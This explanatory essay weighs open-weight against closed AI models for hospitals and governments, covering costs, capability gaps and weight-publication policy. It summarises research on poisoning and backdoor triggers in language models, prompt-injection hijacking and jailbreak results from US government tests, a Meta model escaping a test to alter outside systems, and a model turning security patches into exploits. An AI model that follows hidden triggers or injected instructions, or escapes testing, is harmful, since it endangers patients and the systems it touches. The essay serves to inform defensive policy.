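Suppose a hospital has the model draft 1,000 discharge letters a day. For each letter, the model reads 10,000 tokens of records and writes 2,000 tokens, including its reasoning. The hospital would pay Moonshot $20 a day for reading and $20 for writing, or $14,600 a year. If the hospital bought its own chips and they lasted four years, they would cost $192,000 a year, about 13 times as much. Moonshot can charge so little partly because many customers share its chips, while the hospital's would be idle for much of the night.

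The comparison changes if a smaller model writes good enough letters. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, fits on one H100, which costs $6,250 a year over four years. Other companies might host the same model for less, but the difference would be small enough for the hospital or ministry to choose on other grounds.

One of these might be a law against sending patient records abroad. Another is continuity. In the Kimi example, the hospital would pay at least $177,000 a year more for a model that its supplier can't withdraw. The extra cost is worthwhile only if losing the model would do serious harm and the hospital had no cheaper fallback.

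A hospital can also install the model on computers rented from a cloud company, or pay a company other than the developer to host it. Neither option is always cheaper than using a closed model. In early 2025, according to Solaiman and colleagues, a hosted Llama 3.1 405B cost $5 per million tokens read and $16 per million written, while the closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 and $15. By September 2026, according to Mozilla, the best open-weight model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one.

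### Staff and upkeep

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one technician on duty at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before counting holidays and sick leave. A hospital that already has such a team could add the AI server to its duties. A small clinic would have to hire people or wait until morning for repairs.

Large models also break down more often, because they are spread over many chips. If each chip has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, the chance that at least one of 24 fails is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%. Without spare chips, one failure could stop the whole model, but a full second set of chips would double the cost.

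The staff also have to install security updates, and AI has given them less time to do it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. A hospital with its own AI server has one more system to update quickly.

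A health ministry could spread these costs by running one service for many hospitals. Elkins (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, summarizes a paper that argues for such public support. Open weights "alone are inert", Elkins writes, because most people lack the computing power and engineers to use them. Governments sometimes pay to train models but provide comparatively little money to run them. A shared service would keep its chips busier than a single hospital could, but a fault would affect every hospital at once, so the ministry would need a second site.

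### Dependence that remains

A hospital that runs its own model still relies on chip makers. If Nvidia stopped selling to the hospital's country, the chips the hospital already had would keep working, and it might have several years to find replacements. Losing chip supply is therefore less urgent than losing a paid AI service, which can happen overnight. A hospital that rents its computers could still lose them that quickly.

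Nvidia now also owns Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that Nvidia bought it for nearly $13 billion in September 2026. Hospitals don't need the site to run a model they have already downloaded, and can protect themselves by keeping a backup of the files, but they need some source for the next version.

A license can also keep a hospital or ministry dependent on the developer. Kimi K3.1 Pro comes with its own license, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page. Elkins notes that the Llama license explicitly allows Meta to revoke it. A public hospital would be reluctant to keep using its copy without a valid license.

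The most lasting tie is to the developer's next release, since an old copy gradually falls behind what other hospitals can get.

### The gap between open-weight and closed models

The newest comparison is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), from December 3, 2026. Raschka used an index that combines many tests and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, which is the relevant lag for a ministry whose government has barred it from using Chinese models.

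Epoch AI used a different index and found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It counted an open-weight model as caught up once the closed model was no longer clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones, and developers of closed models don't always release their best models.

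An average can hide large differences between tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly matched Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of using a computer's command line, scoring 65.7% against 66.4%. But it scored 39.4% on a set of very difficult academic questions, compared with 65.8% for a commercial model, and 31.5% on rebuilding whole programs, compared with 65.0%. Its rankings vary too. In October, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. In November, according to 问舟, it ranked 13th on a leaderboard measuring how well models handled real users' tasks.

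Few hospitals could afford to run the best open-weight model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from up to a year earlier. A clinic with one such card should therefore expect to be closer to a year than three months behind the best models.

For much public work, even a year's lag may not matter. Dhruv Amin, whose company makes an AI tool for building apps, told Gillin that using the best models for every task is like "chartering a jet to cross the street." Dheeraj Pandey, who runs a business software company, said open-weight models were almost as accurate as the best closed ones on his company's own test of office tasks. Both companies could save money by using cheaper models, so neither is neutral, but the point is plausible. If a ministry was satisfied with how the best closed model sorted its mail in September,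 it has no reason to reject an open-weight model of about the same ability in December.

Mozilla concludes that open-weight and closed models can both handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, and that open-weight models reach longer tasks about four months after closed models. But it measures the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time. A ministry would need a much higher success rate before it let either kind of model work alone, and would otherwise need someone to check the results.

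Cyber defense is the clearest case of public work that needs the best models, because defenders have to keep up with attackers. Open-weight models are further behind here:

- Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026.
- Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, put it at four to seven months for GLM-5.2, released in June. It had found a lag of six to ten months for earlier models.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models."

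Part of this gap is deliberate. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training so that it could publish the weights, and the model's score on the company's test of exploiting software flaws fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. The drop probably makes no difference to a hospital that wants help with letters, but a national cybersecurity agency would have good reason to pay for a closed model.

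### Switzerland, China and France

Switzerland has gone furthest in building its own model. In September 2025, the public universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing center released Apertus in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages. As Mozilla notes, they also released the training data and code.

By the arithmetic above, the larger Apertus model could run on two H200 chips at full precision, so a hospital could afford it far more easily than Kimi. Offices that don't want to buy chips can use a hosted version from Swisscom, the national telecommunications company. But Apertus was much less capable than the best closed models when it came out, so it suits tasks that need Swiss languages or an auditable training record better than tasks that need the most capable AI.

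Chinese hospitals moved much faster, using a model they hadn't built themselves. DeepSeek released the weights of R1 in January 2025. By early March, at least 300 hospitals were using DeepSeek's models to support diagnosis and other medical decisions, according to an April article in *JAMA* by Dian Zeng, Yiming Qin, Bin Sheng and Tien Yin Wong. They could move this fast because the weights were free, so no hospital had to negotiate a contract with DeepSeek.

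The *JAMA* article asked whether the hospitals had moved too soon. It warned that the models could give false but believable answers and that doctors might rely on them too much. Most of the hospitals ran the models on site to protect patients' privacy, but this made each hospital responsible for its own security, which many were poorly equipped to handle.

The number of hospitals doesn't show whether patients benefited, or even how good the models were. R1 has 671 billion weights, but DeepSeek also published much smaller models trained to imitate R1, including one with 8 billion. Two hospitals that said they used DeepSeek could have had systems of very different quality.

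In 2024 France's digital agency, DINUM, began a more limited government trial of an assistant called Albert. It was tested at France Services, public offices where people get help with taxes, benefits and other paperwork. DINUM built Albert by adapting open-weight models from Meta and Mistral AI. Albert searched official documents and drafted an answer, and an adviser decided what to tell the visitor. Advisers could still look up the documents themselves, so they did not depend on Albert.

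DINUM later gave other public bodies access to several open-weight models through a shared interface. An office that connects its software to the interface can change models without rebuilding everything, so it loses less if one developer stops publishing new versions.

### Hidden behavior in the weights

A hospital can inspect every one of a model's weights and still not know everything the model will do. For example, someone may have tampered with the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

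An attacker may need very little bad data to poison a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. For the largest model, those documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. This suggests that training on a huge amount of clean text may not protect a model from a small amount of poison. However, the backdoor only made the models write gibberish, and the models were far smaller than today's best, so the study doesn't show that 250 documents could make a leading model give subtly dangerous medical advice.

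Adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that some poisoned data had little effect alone but created a backdoor once they added similar clean data. In one experiment, a model trained only on the poisoned data never answered in German. After they added clean data, it answered in German 72% of the time when the user's message contained the name Michael, and never otherwise. In another, adding clean data raised the share of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the trigger was present.

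A hospital that fine-tunes its model might buy a set of training examples, try it on a model and find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by combining it with its own clean records. The experiments that showed this used small language models, and unrelated clean data did not produce the effect by itself, so it may be rare in practice. Still, the hospital should test the finished model, because checking each dataset separately isn't enough.

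Testing can miss backdoors. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors and tried to find the triggers without using the training data. No method reliably found them all. The most successful one tried thousands of candidate words from a list that included the real trigger, but a hospital wouldn't know which words to include. The researchers did find useful warning signs, such as safeguards that were unusually easy to get around.

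When a test finds a problem, it may not show how the problem arose. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports signs of censorship in several released models, including Chinese ones, but does not claim that the censorship was deliberate. A ministry choosing a model for public information may not need to know whether it was, since citizens would get the same incomplete answers either way.

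A hospital can still learn a lot about how a model behaves in ordinary use by testing it. If it tries 3,000 typical requests and finds no dangerous answers, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous answers to such requests is below 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. But the test won't reveal a backdoor triggered by a phrase that appears in none of those requests.

Closed models can have backdoors too, and their customers can't inspect the weights. A closed model's developer can at least search its own training data, which users of most open-weight models can't do. Apertus is an exception because its data is public. But Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that even someone with all the data could miss a problem.

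Some risks are easier to check. A hospital can compare a digital fingerprint of its files with the developer's to confirm that nobody has altered them since publication, although this can't reveal a backdoor that was there from the start. It should also read any code that comes with the weights. Users who follow one set of instructions on Kimi K3.1 Pro's download page allow code supplied with the model to run on their computers.

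Hospitals can also limit the harm from an undetected backdoor by restricting what the model can do. If it can only draft letters for a doctor to check, the doctor has a chance to catch any bad letter the backdoor produces. The backdoor could harm a patient before anyone notices if the model can also order drugs or send records outside the hospital.

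## What have governments decided about access to weights?

Governments also help decide whether a hospital may run an open-weight model and whether a developer may publish one. Since 2024, officials have mostly justified their decisions by pointing to a model's potential for misuse or its country of origin. They have rarely cited society's dependence on AI as a reason to restrict weights. The clearest exception, a US House report from November 2026, is about dependence on China.

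### The 2024 report on open weights

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department whether the government should limit the release of powerful models' weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments and answered in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of weights that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control.

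The question was therefore about dangerous capability from the start. Every hospital in the country could rely on a model that fell outside this definition. NTIA compared three options:

- The government could restrict weights, for example by banning publication or licensing the companies that receive them. This might keep dangerous tools from criminals and rival states, but it would hinder safety research and could drive developers abroad. It would also achieve little if other countries kept publishing.
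- It could monitor the risks and prepare to act on them. This would preserve the benefits of openness, but monitoring costs money and places burdens on companies.
- It could leave developers alone or actively promote openness through subsidies and purchasing. Small businesses and researchers would gain, but officials would know less about new dangers and be less able to respond.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) chose to monitor open model weights rather than restrict them, because it found too little evidence about their marginal risk either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It also warned that an immediate ban on publishing weights would cut off much of the research needed to resolve this uncertainty.

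NTIA wanted officials to decide when to change policy by choosing warning signs for each risk in advance, setting a threshold for each sign, and listing possible responses. In its example of a model that helps someone build a weapon, evaluators would ask how much expertise the person still needs, from a specialized doctorate down to an average adult's knowledge, and where the person could get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local store. A model that let an average adult build the weapon from store-bought materials would be a much stronger candidate for restriction than one useful only to a scientist with a licensed supplier. Even then, NTIA would restrict weights only if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, and would first consider whether controls on the materials might work better.

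Wide use plays a small part in this scheme. NTIA's list of factors for officials to consider includes how many people, organizations and systems use a model or are affected by it. NTIA does not say whether wide use should count for or against restricting access to weights. It could do either, because wider use increases the harm from both a flaw in the model and its removal.

NTIA also wanted the government to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and open-weight models catching up. Restrictions work best during this period, because nobody can remove an ability from models that people have already downloaded. The runway has since shrunk to about three to six months, according to recent comparisons, so officials would have only that long to test a closed model, judge the danger and put a rule into effect. NTIA said in 2024 that the government did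 not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks, and President Trump revoked Biden's order six months later.

### The 2025 export rule and the AI Action Plan

In January 2025, during its last full week, the Biden administration issued the export rule mentioned earlier, the Framework for AI Diffusion. It would have required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Officials were again concerned about capability, fearing that rivals could use such models for weapons and cyberattacks.

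Just Security notes that the rule did not cover open-source models. A company would have needed permission to send its weights to a data center abroad, but not to publish them. Officials said the economic and social benefits of published weights currently outweighed the risks. They also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, because a foreign government could download the better model instead.

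Companies were supposed to start complying with the rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, the Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce it and dropped the controls on weights while keeping those on chips. The rule therefore provides no evidence about whether export controls on closed weights would work.

Two months later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan supported open weights. It argued that startups can use open models without depending on a closed provider, and that many businesses and governments have sensitive data they cannot send to one. It also argued that open models could become global standards, so the United States should want those models to be American.

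The plan let each developer choose whether to publish model weights. It proposed helping researchers and startups get computing power, which makes open models easier to use but does not guarantee that developers will keep releasing them.

### The EU's partial exemption

The European Union's AI Act places lighter duties on developers of open models. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. A developer is exempt from both duties if it releases the model under a license that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use. It still has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

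Under its guidelines, the European Commission does not consider a license "open" if it limits use once a company exceeds a set number of users. Meta's Llama 3.2 license, which sets that limit at 700 million monthly users, would probably not qualify.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate is:

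training operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens of training text

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. For a model that uses only some of its weights at each step, the estimate counts only the weights used. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion weights at each step, so it would cross the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens.

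Developers of models with systemic risk must test them for dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. They may still publish the weights if they can meet these duties, though guarding the files against theft makes sense only until they are published.

The Act comes closest of these laws to treating wide use as a reason for extra duties. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model's reach, and the Commission can designate a model below the computing threshold partly because of how many people use it. If at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to a model, the Commission presumes that its reach gives it a high impact on the market. But this number doesn't show whether the businesses depend on the model, since they might all be able to switch to a rival the same day. It could also miss a popular open-weight model, since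 people can download one without registering. Even when the extra duties apply, they require the developer to test the model and manage its risks, not to keep its weights secret.

### The executive order of June 2026

By 2026, officials in Washington were most concerned about AI that could break into computers. On June 2, two months after Anthropic revealed what its Mythos model could do, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

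The order treats hospitals and utilities as possible victims of cyberattacks, and nothing in it depends on whether a hospital could work without AI. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes AI under the order as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

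The order's section on frontier models also rules out using it to create a mandatory license for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its separate export powers against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner's analysis for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the voluntary system has become voluntary in name only. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on June 26 it released the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing. But a company that has seen a rival lose its two best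 models overnight has good reason to treat a government request as an order.

Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government was now dictating which organizations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The White House disputes this, and an official said the government does not approve private companies' releases. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to cooperate. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check what happens to a company that refuses. In October, outsiders still could not establish which models the framework covers, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) in Lawfare.

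### Open-weight models under the new system

Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University writes in Tech Policy Press that the framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. He thinks this is partly because Nvidia and a group representing smaller technology companies campaigned effectively for open models. The order itself has no such exception, since it defines covered models by their cyber abilities.

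If MacCarthy is right, the government reviews closed models, which their developers could later withdraw, but not models with published weights, which nobody could recall. For example, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test because of a testing company's mistake and altered another business's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting that version from review because more people will be able to run it.

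Reviewing an open model can be useful even though users can strip out its safeguards. Evaluators shouldn't rely on testing the safeguards, but they could remove them and measure what the model can do without them, which matters most if anyone can download it. They could do this during the 30 days before release, while the developer can still decide to keep the weights private. For a Chinese model whose developer won't cooperate, they would have to wait until the weights are published.

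It is unclear whether the US government could stop an American developer from publishing weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. The First Amendment may also limit what officials can do. Some courts have treated source code as speech, and some commenters told NTIA that publishing weights is protected too. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unsettled whether weights are speech but thinks that, even so, any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

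Conner wants Congress to set the rules. A president could then restrict a dangerous model, including an open-weight one, for a limited time. The president would have to disclose the decision, the courts could review it, and Congress might be able to overrule it. Institutions that rely on the model would at least learn why they had lost it and could challenge the decision.

### Bans on Chinese models in government

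The dispute over Chinese open-weight models began when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Within weeks, Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app, and Australia, Taiwan and several US states barred it from government devices. Officials were mainly worried about where users' data would go.

American restrictions have since spread from phones to whole computer systems. On October 19, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security announced an order banning DeepSeek's technology from all federal civilian agencies' systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reports that the order dates from late July. The department's reasons included that DeepSeek has servers in China and that the Chinese government could obtain sensitive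 data, according to Chan's *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (2026).

Those two reasons are strong arguments against using DeepSeek's app but much weaker ones against using its weights, because an agency that ran a downloaded copy on its own isolated servers would send nothing to China. The agency would still have to worry about hidden behavior in the model, which is harder to rule out. China's commerce ministry called the ban an abuse of national security and promised to take "all necessary measures" if the ban substantively harmed China's interests (Zhang (2026), in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*).

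*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals in Congress that would go further but were not yet law in October. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from "foreign entities of concern", including American software built on it. Section 1651 of the Senate's defense bill would ban from the Pentagon models from ten Chinese companies, along with models that others have substantially derived from them through fine-tuning, merging or distillation.

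The rule on derivatives closes a loophole, because a contractor could otherwise fine-tune Qwen slightly and give it an American name. But it would be hard to enforce, since Hugging Face counts more than 150,000 derivatives of Qwen and a contractor may not know what its suppliers used. The Pentagon already bars some of the developers as contractors. In June it placed Alibaba and Baidu on a list of 188 companies that it links to the Chinese military, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Alibaba denies military ties.

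### What the US evaluations found

The government's best published evidence about the models themselves comes from CAISI, part of the federal standards agency NIST. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own servers, so the results did not depend on DeepSeek's app or where the company stores data.

CAISI tested whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent, for example by hiding instructions in an email that the agent reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the leading American models. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated inaccurate Chinese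 government narratives more often than the American models did.

The hijacking result is a good reason for hospitals not to let that model read email and order supplies until they have added their own defenses. It is a weak reason to ban publication, because the flaw affects only people who install the model. The 94% figure also adds little to the case against publishing a model's weights, since a criminal can entirely remove the safeguards from any open-weight model.

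The harm a model can do once someone has removed its safeguards matters more in deciding whether to publish its weights. CAISI later produced more direct evidence on this, finding that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, though well behind the best closed ones.

### The sanctions threat and the replies

On July 21, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the United States could sanction makers of foreign models if it found that they were "stealing from US companies", according to Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026). He was referring to copying by distillation. That week the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using distillation to train Kimi K3. This gave the government a reason to act that was unrelated to dependence or dangerous capability,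 since copying would be just as wrong if the resulting model were harmless and little used.

Caixin's *美财政部威胁制裁中国模型 硅谷200家企业联名反对* (2026) reports that the government had not yet published specific evidence and that nearly 200 companies opposed a ban on Chinese open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also objected, according to Stanciuc's *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back* (2026). The Chinese site IT168 covered two other replies, which challenged the accusation itself. Microsoft's Satya Nadella complained that AI companies claim a right to train on public data but forbid others to train on their models' answers. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argued that if distillation were enough to make a good model, the United States would have many better open ones. He credited China's strong and unusually collaborative research teams.

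Distillation is not sufficient, as Delangue argues, but it may still help a great deal. In November, a person familiar with Z.ai's plans said that better defenses against distillation were part of the reason its next large model, GLM-5.5, was delayed, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Another critic of restrictions is Aaron Ginn, who runs a data center company. In the Washington Examiner's *America can't afford to restrict open-source AI models* (2026), he argues that governments want critical systems to "operate without external permission", which is possible only with models they run themselves. If Washington restricted American open models, he writes, those governments would build on Chinese ones. Ginn's company gains when more organizations run their own models, but events in June gave his argument some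 support. The day after the order against Anthropic, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model anyone could run regardless of borders, and a day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Qwen (Lawfare). Both models must have been in preparation well before the order, so it affected how companies could market such models more than whether they existed.

The administration has so far avoided the strongest measures. In June, a panel of US agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts what Americans can export to listed companies. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Zhou found that, as of October, it had still not listed any companies over distillation. SiliconANGLE says that listing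 Chinese developers would have effectively required American companies to get a license to use their models. That is less certain for weights already online, since downloading a file from a Chinese company does not export anything to it.

### Dependence on China

In November 2026, leaders of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) made dependence central to the case against Chinese models. Their joint report with another committee finds that China releases open weights as a strategy to make other countries dependent, and that it has begun to profit from this. The chairmen compare the models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Removing it took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

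The comparison with Huawei is useful but imperfect. Workers had to climb towers to replace Huawei's equipment, whereas an office that uses a standard interface can change models by installing new files. China also can't switch off a copy that runs on someone else's server. But replacing a model could still be slow and expensive for a company that has fine-tuned it, tested its products with it and trained its staff to work with it. A company that doesn't know its supplier uses Qwen can't start replacing it. The committee found that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

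Organizations that rely on a Chinese developer mostly rely on it for its next release, so their best protection is a good alternative. The committee's first group of recommendations is to build an American alternative, and the second is to find out which models organizations are running. American companies have started building alternatives. In October, Reflection AI, a startup in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released an open-weight coding model with 501 billion weights.

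### Dario Amodei's position

Because Anthropic keeps its weights private and has warned about Chinese distillation, people sometimes assume that it wants to ban open models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this in July 2026, saying that the company had never advocated a ban. According to SiliconANGLE, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and proposed three other measures:

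- The government should control exports of the powerful chips that companies use to train and run AI.
- It should prevent distillation on an industrial scale.
- It should require safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed.

The position depends on what a model can do, not on whether a hospital needs it. It also suits Anthropic's business, since the first two measures would slow Chinese companies that offer cheaper competitors to Claude. This doesn't make the measures wrong, but they would affect users of open models even though they wouldn't restrict published weights.

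The government has since introduced a rule, effective November 19, requiring licenses intended to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centers outside China. People who spoke to Reuters for the story in The Business Times said Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. A ministry in another country that runs Kimi could keep its copy but might wait twice as long for a better version.

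Anthropic has taken its own steps against distillation. Zhou reports that the company said in October that its new defenses had cut by 90% to 99% the amount of Claude's reasoning that others could extract, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. The company acknowledged that these defenses could also disrupt legitimate users. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that such defenses could reduce the need for the government to intervene against open models.

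Safety tests that apply to both open and closed models would be harder for open models to pass. If a test found that a closed model could break into a water utility's computers, the developer might still release it safely by blocking such requests and closing suspicious accounts. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on either method after publishing the weights, so it would have to make a model that lacks the ability, as Moonshot tried to do when it removed cybersecurity material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. The extra difficulty is justified if the aim is to prevent the same harm, but a strict enough test would effectively ban publishing the weights of the most capable models.

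### Barring a model from essential services

The order on DeepSeek bars a federal agency from using its models but does not stop a private hospital from downloading them, a university from studying them or DeepSeek from publishing more. A government could extend this approach to hospitals and power companies, for instance by requiring any model to pass a test for hijacking before it gets access to patient records or control systems.

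Rules on how hospitals and other institutions use a model can address the dangers of relying on it, such as a backdoor, bad medical advice or a developer that stops providing updates. Officials can enforce these rules because they know where the hospitals are and already inspect them. The rules also raise fewer free-speech problems than a ban on publication, since nobody needs permission to release a file. But they don't stop a criminal from using the same model to attack a hospital from outside.

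A ban on publication has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. If it came before release and other countries cooperated, it could keep a dangerous model from criminals, but it would also keep it from a clinic that wanted its own copy for harmless work. After release, the government could still act against sites that distribute the weights and cloud companies that run them, as MacCarthy recommends, though this would mainly affect large models.

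MacCarthy would also make access to the American market depend on passing a safety review, to give Chinese developers a reason to cooperate. China may be willing to work with the United States on shared dangers such as biological weapons. But a threat to exclude Chinese models would become less believable the more American institutions relied on them.

A ban on federal use can also affect private users. The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that the federal order may influence which models software and cloud companies choose. Suppose a company sells the same scheduling software to federal veterans' hospitals and private hospitals. If the FIREWALL Act passed, the company would have to remove any banned Chinese model from the federal version. To avoid maintaining two versions, it would probably remove the model for private hospitals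 too, even though no law forbade them to use it.

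## Can access be secured without publishing the weights?

A hospital can rely on electricity without owning a power station. Lawmakers made electricity and telephone service dependable mainly by imposing duties on the companies that owned the networks. Governments could similarly leave a closed AI model's weights with its developer and regulate the service. A few institutions could also hold unpublished copies of the weights.

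### Duties on the developer

The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) make the fullest case for this approach in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They divide the AI industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and propose regulating parts of it with the law that American legislators developed for railroads, telephones and other networks.

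A developer with a duty to serve customers on equal terms would have to publish its prices and charge them to everyone. It could not turn away a hospital for buying software from a rival, or give its own medical app faster answers than a competitor's app.

Companies required to offer equal terms could still refuse some requests, since these laws usually allow limited exceptions. Anthropic could still forbid using Claude for mass surveillance if it applied the ban to every customer. A stricter rule allowing customers to use the service for anything legal would prevent such a ban. Narechania and Sitaraman also consider making model companies liable for what their users do, which would push the companies to screen customers. Lawmakers who wanted both equal terms and liability would have to list the acceptable reasons for refusing a customer.

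Requiring developers to give notice before they retire a model would address sudden withdrawals. American telephone companies have long needed the Federal Communications Commission's approval before they stop serving a community. Anthropic set its own 60-day notice period for retiring models. A law could require a year's notice for models that hospitals use in essential work, and let the developer charge those hospitals for keeping the old version running.

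Continuity plans protect access against accidents. A regulator could require a developer to keep a second copy of its service on another company's cloud and to practice switching to it. The plan has to cover both the data center and the network between the customer and the model, as the November 2025 Cloudflare failure showed.

Price rules are the hardest to write. Regulators of traditional utilities often limit what a company may collect in a year:

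allowed revenue = running costs + this year's share of the investment + allowed return × investment

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training a model and $300 million a year on running it, and regulators allow a 10% return. If regulators spread the training cost over four years, the developer may collect $650 million in the first year (300 + 250 + 100), or $6.50 per million tokens if customers use 100 trillion tokens a year. If regulators instead expect the model to be out of date after one year and charge the whole training cost to that year, the developer may collect $1.4 billion, or $14 per million tokens. The price more than doubles because of a guess about how long the model will last. A simpler rule would limit how fast a developer can raise prices for existing customers, who find it hardest to leave.

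Narechania and Sitaraman would also use two tools that work on the market as a whole. One is separation, which bars a company from competing with its own customers. A 1906 law stopped American railroads from carrying most goods they had a stake in, so they had no reason to favor their own shipments. A similar rule could stop cloud companies from also selling models. Regulators find separation easier to enforce than equal treatment because they can see which businesses a company owns, whereas proving discrimination often depends on complaints that customers are afraid to make.

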